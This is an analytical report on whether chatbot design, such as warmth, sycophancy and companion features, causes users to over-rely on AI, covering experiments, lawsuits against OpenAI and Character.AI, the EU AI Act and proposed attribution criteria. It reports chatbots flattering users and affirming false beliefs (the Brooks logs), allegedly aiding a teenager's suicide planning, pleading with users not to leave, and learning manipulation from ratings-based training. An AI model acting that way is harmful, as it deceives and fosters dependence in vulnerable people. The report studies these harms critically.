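The analyst would need to know which version each person had and how they had used ChatGPT before. The analyst would also need a sample of wrong answers from both versions, because the update may have changed how often the model was wrong as well as how readily people believed it. The logs would have to record what users did next, such as opening a source, challenging the answer or returning with a similar question. Some users would have to answer a survey about what they did outside the app, and the data would have to include people who stopped using it.

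### Product changes as natural experiments

Without the A/B data, researchers can treat a release or withdrawal as a natural experiment, an event that changes the product for reasons unrelated to any particular user. The simplest design compares behaviour before and after. A plain comparison of averages would mistake an existing trend for an effect, so researchers often fit an interrupted time series:

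reliance on day t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (days since the change) + error

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, b is the existing trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is any change in the trend.

*Large Language Lovers* (2026) applies this design to posts in r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a Reddit community for people with AI partners, around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many ChatGPT users had become attached to GPT-4o and complained that its successor had forgotten their rapport. OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying users. A jump in unhappy posts on the release date would be good evidence that the change upset people in the community. But it would not show how many of them had relied on GPT-4o too much, or how users who never post reacted.

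The April update is more useful to study than most releases because OpenAI also reversed it. If over-reliance rose with the update and fell after the withdrawal, a coincidence would be less likely. However, the timing complicates the comparison. The update reached everyone on a Friday and OpenAI began removing it on Monday, so most of the time that everyone had it fell on a weekend, when people may use ChatGPT differently. An analyst would have to compare it with earlier weekends. The change to the hidden instructions and the publicity also came before the rollback was complete, and habits or beliefs that users formed in those days could persist after the rollback.

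The earlier version is also a doubtful reference design, because it may already have encouraged over-reliance. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, reports that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

A staggered rollout can rule out some of these alternative explanations, because people who have not yet received the change show what would have happened without it. Suppose users in the first group accept 30% of wrong answers before an update and 38% after it, while those still waiting go from 32% to 34% over the same days. The difference-in-differences estimate is

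(38 − 30) − (34 − 32) = 6 percentage points

The groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the update. Rolling out the update in random order makes that assumption much safer. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI's rollback was also staggered, with free users getting the old version back overnight and paying users later that day. But a gap of a few hours is too short to measure much, and free and paying users may follow different trends.

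When OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate (2026). They had kept choosing it months after newer models arrived, so their reaction is weak evidence of how the average user would respond.

### Who holds the data

Outsiders can sometimes study product changes through public logs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to test whether updates to GPT models reduced the diversity of ideas in users' conversations. To limit the effect of self-selection, the analysis follows the most active 1% of users and controls for each user's identity. All six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The method could also measure signs of over-reliance, although each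 update changes many features at once and WildChat's most active users are not typical.

Only the company behind a commercial product knows who received which version and when, and even its records may be incomplete. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in conversations that users had rated. To protect privacy, OpenAI's researchers stored only the classifiers' labels for their platform study, so nobody can use that dataset to investigate new questions about wrong answers.

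Privacy is a serious objection to handing raw conversations to outsiders, particularly when they concern illness or relationships. Companies could instead run an outside researcher's analysis on their own servers and release only group totals. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published the prompts for their classifiers, so part of the method is available. Outsiders would still need the assignment records and some way to verify that the company had run the analysis as agreed. (People suing OpenAI over GPT-4o may obtain some internal records by another route.)

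Consent is harder to settle. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. An A/B test of a chatbot's personality comes close to such an experiment, even when the company measures only clicks and ratings. Asking for consent would make the sample less representative, since the most dependent users might be unusually keen or reluctant to take part. But if the company randomly assigned versions among those who agreed, it could still estimate the design's effect on them.

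## What regulators and courts treat as evidence of design

Lawsuits and investigations can force a company to hand over records that outside researchers never see. They also produce claims of very different weight. A complaint contains only allegations. A judge who lets a claim go ahead usually assumes for the moment that the allegations are true. A settlement ends a dispute without deciding who was right. A finding carries more weight, but by late October 2026 the chatbot cases described here had produced none on whether a chatbot's manner made anyone rely on it too much.

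### Internal documents in the Amazon Prime case

The best example of design evidence comes from online shopping. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid subscription. The FTC alleged that Amazon used dark patterns to enrol people without their consent and obstruct those who tried to cancel. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in that process.

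In one internal document, an Amazon employee wrote that driving subscriptions was "a bit of a shady world". Such remarks suggest that the company knew of the problem, but they do not show how large it was. Other documents came closer to doing so. Business Insider reported in 2022 that cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point in 2017, after Amazon introduced its Iliad cancellation process. The FTC also alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected clearer designs because these would have hurt profits. If that is true, the company had a clearer design to compare with its own and some idea of how much the difference affected profits.

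Amazon replied that it made joining and cancelling Prime clear and simple, which would mean that people who enrolled by accident had missed a clear notice. In September 2025 a federal judge found that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. That finding concerns the order in which information appeared on the page. The company settled a few days into the trial for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, and admitted no wrongdoing, so the jury never decided whether the design had tricked people.

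A cancellation process is easier to study than a conversation because customers see the same pages and the outcome is a click. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is an A/B test of two versions. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 states has demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged. If those records include the tests of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, the states may obtain this kind of evidence, which the public complaints against the company lack.

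### Replika and Character.AI

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika, a companion app from the US company Luka. They alleged that Luka advertised unproven benefits and designed its chatbots to foster emotional dependence. Their evidence on design consisted mainly of the app's adverts, its visible behaviour and published research on companion apps. Like an audit, this evidence covers the app's features but not their effect on users. The complaint did not by itself establish any of its allegations.

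Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million later that year. It found that Luka lacked a legal basis for processing users' data, gave them inadequate privacy information and had no effective age checks, although the company said it excluded minors. These violations concern data protection rather than reliance, and a company could commit them even if its chatbot had a neutral manner.

The first major US ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on characters that presented themselves as real people, and that the app lacked proper age checks. Her evidence included his conversations and his withdrawal from other activities after he began using the app. Comparing one person's behavior before and after using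 the app cannot by itself exclude other reasons for his decline.

Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of speech and also argued that its app was not a product. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, but not for claims arising from ideas or expression within it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

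The judge's distinction works well for a missing age check, which involves no expression. A warm or flattering manner is harder to classify because it exists only in the wording of replies. A plaintiff could describe warmth as a setting that applies to every conversation, like the multiplier Kirk and colleagues used to adjust it in their experiments. The company could answer that each affectionate sentence is expression. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms in January 2026, so the case left this question open.

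### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. They attribute this to design choices, including simulated empathy, memory of past conversations and a tendency to agree. They also argue that a safer design was available. According to their complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without ending the conversation, although ChatGPT could already refuse requests for copyrighted text.

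In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and alleged that Adam had misused the product. It said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had evaded its safeguards. OpenAI also cited its terms of use, under which minors needed parental consent and users were not to use ChatGPT for self-harm or treat its output as their only source of truth.

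These points bear on different questions. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts concern cause, since they make it more plausible that he would have been in danger with any chatbot or none. The terms of use concern responsibility, as they did in the bromide case. The 100 referrals show how ChatGPT behaved, but a referral may have little effect if the chatbot then continues the conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That is evidence about design, because the weakness depends on the length of the conversation and could affect any user.

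The Raines' claims remain allegations. When Florida's lawyers described the case in their own lawsuit ten months later, they cited the family's complaint but no judgment.

### Florida's complaint

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to agree with users, imitate human feeling and suggest further topics, because longer conversations bring in training data and sell subscriptions. Only the allegations about OpenAI's public statements rest on the state's own knowledge. The state makes the others on "information and belief", relying largely on news reports, studies and other people's lawsuits.

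The most detailed evidence of how ChatGPT talks to users is in the chat logs of Allan Brooks, who came to believe over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined them and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. When Brooks asked whether the theory was real, ChatGPT assured him that it was. It also told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one.

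Brooks did question what ChatGPT told him, but he put his questions to ChatGPT, which was misleading him. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that his belief in his theory collapsed after he described it to Google's Gemini, which gave it almost no chance of being true. This suggests that a different chatbot might not have misled him, but the comparison is imperfect because Gemini assessed the theory in a new conversation, while ChatGPT was responding after weeks of exchanges with him.

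Other evidence in the complaint is weaker. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio does not show sycophancy unless one knows how often "yes" was the right answer. Florida also cites the trial of physicians in Pakistan as evidence that ChatGPT's design harms thinking, but the trial did not vary the design. OpenAI could cite the same trial to argue that people defer to any machine. Florida also relies on the finding that heavier users of ChatGPT became lonelier, but the MIT Media Lab does not treat that association as causal.

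The complaint also applies an admission by OpenAI too broadly. It names five people who used GPT-4o, including Adam Raine and Brooks, and says OpenAI has since admitted that this model was "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the update it released in late April 2025, after Adam Raine's death on 11 April. The model may well have been sycophantic before the update, but that needs separate evidence.

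Florida emphasizes OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o, alleging that the company moved the release to the day before a Google launch and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. If true, these claims support the charge of negligence, but they do not show how the model's warmth or agreement affected users. The Amazon documents were more informative about effects on users.

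### The suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The states present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and build dependency. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes their theory that ChatGPT earned people's trust by being agreeable, then abused it by giving dangerous medical advice and supporting delusions. This would be engineered reliance if the states could show that fewer people would have accepted the same advice from a less agreeable chatbot.

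The eight states coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the suits, so they are not eight independent assessments. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to award penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some states also want to restrict self-improving models, which has little to do with how users respond to a chatbot.

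OpenAI responded that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The company also pointed to parental controls and break reminders. An average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who are the people most of these complaints describe. The safeguards are more relevant, but a list of them does not show how well they work.

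Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the allegation that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions "to earn the trust and further engagement of its users". Florida's complaint contains the same phrase, and the lawyer Ashley Keller represents both states. Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that Texas wants OpenAI to block minors and to have a court-appointed evaluator approve its new models. It also notes that Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, was running for the US Senate with support from Elon Musk, whose chatbot competes with ChatGPT. This context is a reason to read the state's press releases with care, but it does not make the allegations false.

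A victory for Texas might reveal little about over-reliance on chatbots. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain that the state reads its consumer law as covering deceptive statements even if no consumer relied on them or was harmed. "Relied" here means believing the company's claims about its product, rather than believing the chatbot. On the state's reading, Texas could win by proving that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, without showing that the chatbot's manner led anyone to accept a wrong answer.

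Bot Mutiny reported on 24 October that no court had ruled on the Texas claims. Bernard and Hendrix described the Florida claims and those of the eight other states as still pending in nine state courts. Many of the private suits are now part of a coordinated proceeding in California.

OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her case is less relevant to over-reliance because someone who asks a chatbot how a weapon works is not deferring to bad advice.

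### How product liability law tests a design

US courts decide whether a design is defective using tests developed for physical products. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Florida argues that nobody would expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm. The test is harder to apply to ordinary wrong answers. OpenAI's adverts may lead people to expect reliable advice, but OpenAI tells them in its terms not to depend on it. A court would have to decide which shaped an ordinary user's expectations.

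A second test weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. California lets plaintiffs use either test. If a plaintiff there shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Much depends on which benefits count. Florida claims that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh any benefit of having an AI chatbot available, so it has the difficult task of arguing against everything useful that people do with it. If the claim were only about flattery, the state would have to show only that the dangers of flattery outweigh its benefits.

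Many courts also ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm, and some require the plaintiff to prove it. This is the legal counterpart of choosing a reference design. Florida says that OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams, which might have led to a better product but is not a design that anyone could test. Florida also proposes the same chatbot without its harmful features, but doesn't specify which features it would remove or how removing them would affect ChatGPT's good advice. Audits could help to fill this gap by showing that competing or later models work without a given feature.

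Even a well-designed product can be defective if it lacks adequate warnings. Florida alleges that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or cause addiction in teenagers. A plaintiff usually also has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm, and warnings had mixed success in the experiments by Skitka and by Orchinik and Rand. If people defer to machines so readily that warnings fail, the claim about warnings becomes weaker, but the claim about design may become stronger because changing the product is then the only remedy likely to work.

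Companies can also argue that the user misused the product. That defence is strongest when the misuse was unforeseeable, since designers are generally expected to allow for mistakes they can predict. Researchers have long documented automation bias, so a chatbot developer can hardly claim that users' deference was a surprise. The defence is more plausible when a user deliberately evades a safeguard, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did. But a court could still ask how easy the safeguard was to evade and whether the company knew that teenagers were evading it.

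### Proving the cause in a vulnerable person

Many of the people in these cases were already unwell or in distress. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared his delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness does not automatically defeat the claim. Under a long-standing rule of injury law, a company that contributes to an injury cannot escape liability on the grounds that a healthier person would have suffered less.

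The plaintiff still has to prove that the design contributed. Civil courts generally ask whether this is more likely than not, and even a strong experiment may fall short of that standard. Suppose that p₁ is the share of users who accept a wrong answer from the design at issue and p₀ is the share who accept it from the reference design. If the design never makes anyone more sceptical, then for a randomly chosen user who accepted the answer,

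probability that the design caused it = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The table applies this formula to the two invented examples from earlier sections and to an illustration of the doubled odds that Yazan and colleagues found for warmth.

| Example | Reference design | Design at issue | Probability that the design caused one acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dosage | 25% | 40% | 38% |
| Low-trust users, warm chatbot | 20% | 25% | 20% |
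| High-trust users, warm chatbot | 40% | 65% | 38% |
| Doubled odds, starting from an even chance | 50% | 67% | 25% |

None of these reaches 50%, although each design misleads many additional people. The probability exceeds 50% only when the design more than doubles the rate of acceptance. Some US courts have used this threshold when plaintiffs rely on statistics to show that a drug or chemical caused an illness. A design could therefore cause thousands of mistakes without any individual victim being able to prove from the statistics alone that it caused theirs. If the design does make some people more sceptical, the formula gives only the minimum probability.

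Individual records can change these odds. A log might show that someone was about to call a doctor and decided against it after the chatbot's reassurance, or that the person had made up their mind before the conversation began. Doctors and relatives may know about earlier crises. A state that seeks a court order to change a product doesn't have to identify which users the design misled, because its case concerns the whole population of users.

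### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act regulates some designs directly. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the object or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation (loneliness is not listed), with the object or effect of distorting behaviour in a harmful way.

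Article 5 refers to what people would otherwise have decided, which resembles the comparison behind engineered reliance, and a randomised experiment would be good evidence for it. But Article 5 also has a significant-harm threshold, which makes it much harder to meet. A warm manner that leads users to accept a few more wrong answers about films would be engineered reliance but would fall far short of that threshold.

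"Object or effect" suggests that regulators need not prove that a company meant to distort behaviour. The word "purposefully" complicates this, because training can teach a chatbot to flatter users without anyone intending it. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines say that the ban can cover systems that pick up manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback, but they treat companies that have taken appropriate preventive measures more leniently.

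### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. An amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026, but the delay does not affect their argument.

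Laux and Ruschemeier first object that the Act places the explicit duty to raise awareness of automation bias only on the provider, which controls only some of its causes. The provider controls the instructions and how the interface presents information, but the bias also depends on tiredness, personality, training, workload, the difficulty of the task and accountability for the result. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, decides how many cases each person reviews, how much training they receive and who gets the job. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement should be read to include awareness of automation bias, so far as deployers control its causes.

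A hospital might buy a diagnostic system with a clear display and a good warning about over-reliance, then give each doctor twice as many scans as they can check. The provider would arguably have met Article 14's requirements, but the doctors would still approve the machine's mistakes. Conversely, a careful hospital may be unable to compensate for an interface that hides the system's uncertainty. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that, under the Act, a design that encourages automation bias is not a reason to classify a system as high-risk.

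A duty of awareness may also achieve little, because providers could satisfy its wording with a notice that few people remember. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue for measures that demonstrably reduce automation bias. They warn that providers might protect themselves by encouraging overseers to reject too much of the system's advice. The resulting under-reliance would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions.

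Their second objection is that a single decision can rarely show that automation bias was at work, because someone may approve a wrong recommendation for many reasons, including honest agreement. Psychologists usually detect the bias by comparing many decisions in experiments, and re-enacting one workplace's decisions after the fact would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is more practical. An expert could examine the overseers' training or look for time stamps that show approvals too quick for a real check. Such evidence can show that the conditions favoured automation bias, but it is weaker evidence that the bias caused a particular decision.

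It may also be unclear whether the decision was wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a recruitment system's provider says each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. That is below the provider's target, but a reasonable overseer might still consider the result fair because the numbers are so small. A court that disagreed would have to decide whether the overseer had deferred to the machine or made a different judgement about fairness.

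EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, which concerned credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked beyond who formally made the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the machine's output, even when a person has the power to overrule it. This test concerns how much influence the output had, so a court could apply it without deciding whether the person deferred because of their own psychology or the system's design.

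Article 14 will not apply to most conversations with chatbots. It covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education, and is written for organisations that have appointed someone to oversee the system. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal purposes, so someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home has no overseer and no right under Article 14 to learn about automation bias.

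Injured users may get more help from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely, the court must presume the link unless the company rebuts it.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. They must also maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must take measures against sexually explicit content and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue.

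These rules address deception and some of the most serious dangers, but they don't stop a chatbot from flattering adults or pleading with them to stay. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using the product, but legislators removed that provision before the law passed. A companion app can therefore comply with SB 243 and still produce engineered reliance. A violation, such as a missing reminder, would not prove that the app had produced it.

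## Criteria for attributing over-reliance to a system's design

Laws and court rulings can leave open whether a chatbot's design makes people rely on it too much, so evaluators need a separate test. No regulator or standards body has adopted one. The nine criteria below are based on the combined evidence in earlier sections, and another evaluator could reasonably choose different ones.

Five criteria concern cause. The case for blaming the design is stronger if:

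- over-reliance falls when the same kind of users get a feasible alternative;
- it varies with the strength of the feature;
- the feature makes people accept more wrong or harmful outputs, and not only more good ones;
- the effect appears across types of user, or the evaluator can identify the group it is confined to;
- the effect persists after a warning or training.

The other four criteria concern responsibility: whether the provider could foresee the effect, knew of it or could have tested for it, gained from it, and had a workable alternative. Adding the two groups into a score out of nine would make little sense, because a feature can be profitable without affecting reliance, or can have a large effect that nobody could have predicted.

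### Four axes of manipulation

Several of the criteria adapt ideas from research on manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses mainly on manipulation that no designer planned.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, which links the system's actions, the things they affect and the reward. If a path runs from the actions to the reward through the user's mood or beliefs, the system has an incentive to change them. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings has this incentive because pleased users give better ratings, though it may never learn to act on it.

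Intent here means the AI system's intent, not its designers'. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. Requiring intent distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident, but researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and some proposed tests require access to the system's internal model of the world. If the definition left out intent, a system that happened to produce one manipulative message while trying things out in training would count as manipulative.

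Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if they know about it but do not accept it. Harm depends on whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. To judge that, an evaluator needs a baseline for what would have happened otherwise and a view about which changes in a person are bad.

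The criteria for cause draw most on the harm axis, since they compare how many wrong or harmful outputs people accept under two designs. The question of whether the provider gained applies the incentives axis to the company's revenue instead of the model's reward. The criterion about warnings is related to covertness, because an effect that disappears once people know about it probably depended on their not knowing.

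The criteria for cause do not include intent, because engineered reliance does not require it. Leaving intent out is also safer here than in a definition of manipulation, because a single accidental message is unlikely to produce a stable difference between large groups of randomly assigned users, and finding engineered reliance does not mean accusing anyone of manipulation. The developers' intent still matters for responsibility, although Carroll and colleagues stress that designers must ensure their systems are safe even when those systems behave unexpectedly.

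### Evidence of cause

The table sets out what would satisfy each criterion for cause and what would count against it.

| Criterion | Strong evidence | Weaker evidence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance falls with a feasible alternative | A randomised comparison with the same errors in both versions, repeated with a second reference design | Behaviour before and after a product change | No difference in a study large enough to detect one |
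| It varies with the strength of the feature | Random assignment to three or more strengths | A comparison of products that have more or less of the feature | No change across a wide range of strengths |
| People accept more wrong or harmful outputs | A clear rise in an experiment that also tests good outputs | A rise in an experiment with wrong outputs only | A rise for good outputs only |
| The effect appears across users, or in an identified group | Separate estimates for groups chosen in advance | Similar average effects in different samples | An effect in one subgroup that a second study fails to find |
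| It persists after a warning or training | Random assignment of both the design and the warning | An effect among users who had all seen a warning | A warning that removes the effect |

The comparison with an alternative is the only essential criterion, because "engineered reliance" means the difference that this comparison measures. The other criteria help an evaluator judge how general the effect is and which remedy might work.

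Strengthening a design feature need not increase its effect at every step. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting and was lower at the warmest. That pattern is still evidence that the design affected attachment.

A feature can satisfy the criterion about wrong outputs even if it also makes people accept more correct ones, as warmth seemed to do in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. The company could object that removing the feature would lead people to accept fewer correct outputs, but that is an argument against the remedy and doesn't change whether the feature caused the over-reliance.

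The criterion about types of user is easy to misapply, because users of every type can make the same error even when the design did not cause it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

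Experience helped the radiologists, but even the experts were often misled. This is strong evidence that deference is widespread among radiologists, but it is little evidence about design, because the study did not compare interfaces. To satisfy the criterion, the *difference* between two designs would have to appear at several levels of experience.

Tests of warnings require the same care, since ordinary automation bias also persists after a warning. Suppose that 40% of users accept a wrong dosage from a warm chatbot and 25% accept it from a neutral one, as in the example from the first section, and that a warning lowers these figures to 30% and 18%. The design effect has only fallen from 15 points to 12. A test of the warm version alone would show that many users still accepted the error after the warning, but not how much of that was due to warmth.

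The content of the warning also matters. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that telling people they are talking to an AI does not stop them from forming a close emotional connection with it, and cites evidence that such labels can even increase trust. But these labels only identify the chatbot as a machine. A fair test of this criterion would use a warning that describes the feature itself, such as flattery or warmth, and its effect on people's judgement.

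### Evidence of responsibility

The best evidence that a provider could have foreseen an effect is a warning from its own staff or research on the same feature that predates the product's release. Research on a related feature is weaker evidence. By this standard, emotional attachment to chatbots has been foreseeable for decades. Krook recounts that Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it.

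The effect of warmth on factual judgement was harder to predict. Earlier research on warmth had produced mixed findings, and Yazan and colleagues describe their result as the first empirical evidence that warmth increases agreement with a chatbot's wrong answers. A company that released a warm chatbot in 2023 could fairly say that nobody had demonstrated this effect, but that would be harder to say about a product released now.

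Internal test results are the strongest evidence that a provider knew how its design would affect users. Public statements can also help, but they may prove less than they seem to. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 630,000 people out of 900 million. The estimate shows that OpenAI knew many vulnerable people were using ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT had caused their condition or that OpenAI knew how a change in the chatbot's manner would affect them.

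The criterion includes what the provider could have tested for, because a provider should not benefit from avoiding a test it could have run. Hilbert goes further and supports a rebuttable presumption. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the provider would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. This is a sensible rule for deciding who must produce evidence, since the provider holds most of it. But using it to decide cause would attribute too many mistakes to design, because people would sometimes have made the same mistake with any design. Careful testing before release that found no effect should count in the provider's favour.

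Evidence of gain ranges from documents that link a feature to revenue down to the general fact that a company earns more when people stay longer. Evidence that the feature drove customers away would count against this criterion. Gain is probably the least important of the four, because a charity could make people over-rely on its chatbot without earning anything.

A workable alternative design is easiest to prove when the provider or a competitor already offers one. A laboratory prototype is weaker evidence, since it may be too expensive or too unpleasant to use. The criterion is not met if, under every alternative, the harm from users rejecting good advice would outweigh the benefit of their rejecting bad advice.

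Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, gives an ethical argument for why such facts create obligations. A financial firm might give its advisers scripts and follow-up routines designed to win clients' personal trust. If a client then confides in her adviser and comes to depend on the advice, the firm can't say that she chose to trust it, because the firm designed the system that produced her reliance, knew the system would have this effect and benefited from it. Lange adds that the firm has these obligations even if it meant no harm, and that a disclaimer in the contract would not cancel them.

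The analogy fits companion apps well, since companies market them as friends or partners, but it fits general assistants less well. Lange's principle is that people incur obligations when they *intentionally* lead others to form expectations, but an assistant may have become warm as a by-product of training. In that case, the argument for responsibility has to rest on what the company could have found out and changed.

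### Three cases

The criteria give different results in three cases from the experiments described earlier: a physician who accepts a plainly presented wrong diagnosis, a warm chatbot whose users agree with more of its errors, and a companion app that pleads with people not to leave. The evidence on responsibility assumes that a company sells a product like the one in the experiment. A dash means that the studies provide no usable evidence.

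| Criterion | Physician, plain wrong diagnosis | Warm chatbot | Companion app that pleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with a feasible alternative | — | Yes, in one experiment, but the size is uncertain | Yes, for time spent after a goodbye |
| Varies with strength | — | — | — |
| More wrong or harmful outputs accepted | — | Yes, but right answers rose about as much | — |
| Appears across users | — | Average effect only | Average effect only |
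| Persists after a warning | — | — | — |
| Foreseeable | Yes, from research since the 1990s | Partly | Yes |
| Known or testable | Testable | Testable | Testable |
| Provider gained | — | — | Probably, since revenue depends on engagement |
| Workable alternative | — | Yes, a neutral version | Yes, a polite farewell |
| Verdict on cause | Over-reliance, but no evidence of a design effect | Probable engineered reliance | A clear design effect, but no evidence of over-reliance |

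The physician's column is mostly empty because participants in the studies all used the same interface. Doctors do accept wrong advice from a plain display, and automation bias is enough to explain this until someone compares displays. However, the dashes in the column do not rule out the design as a cause, since a different screen might have prevented some of the errors.

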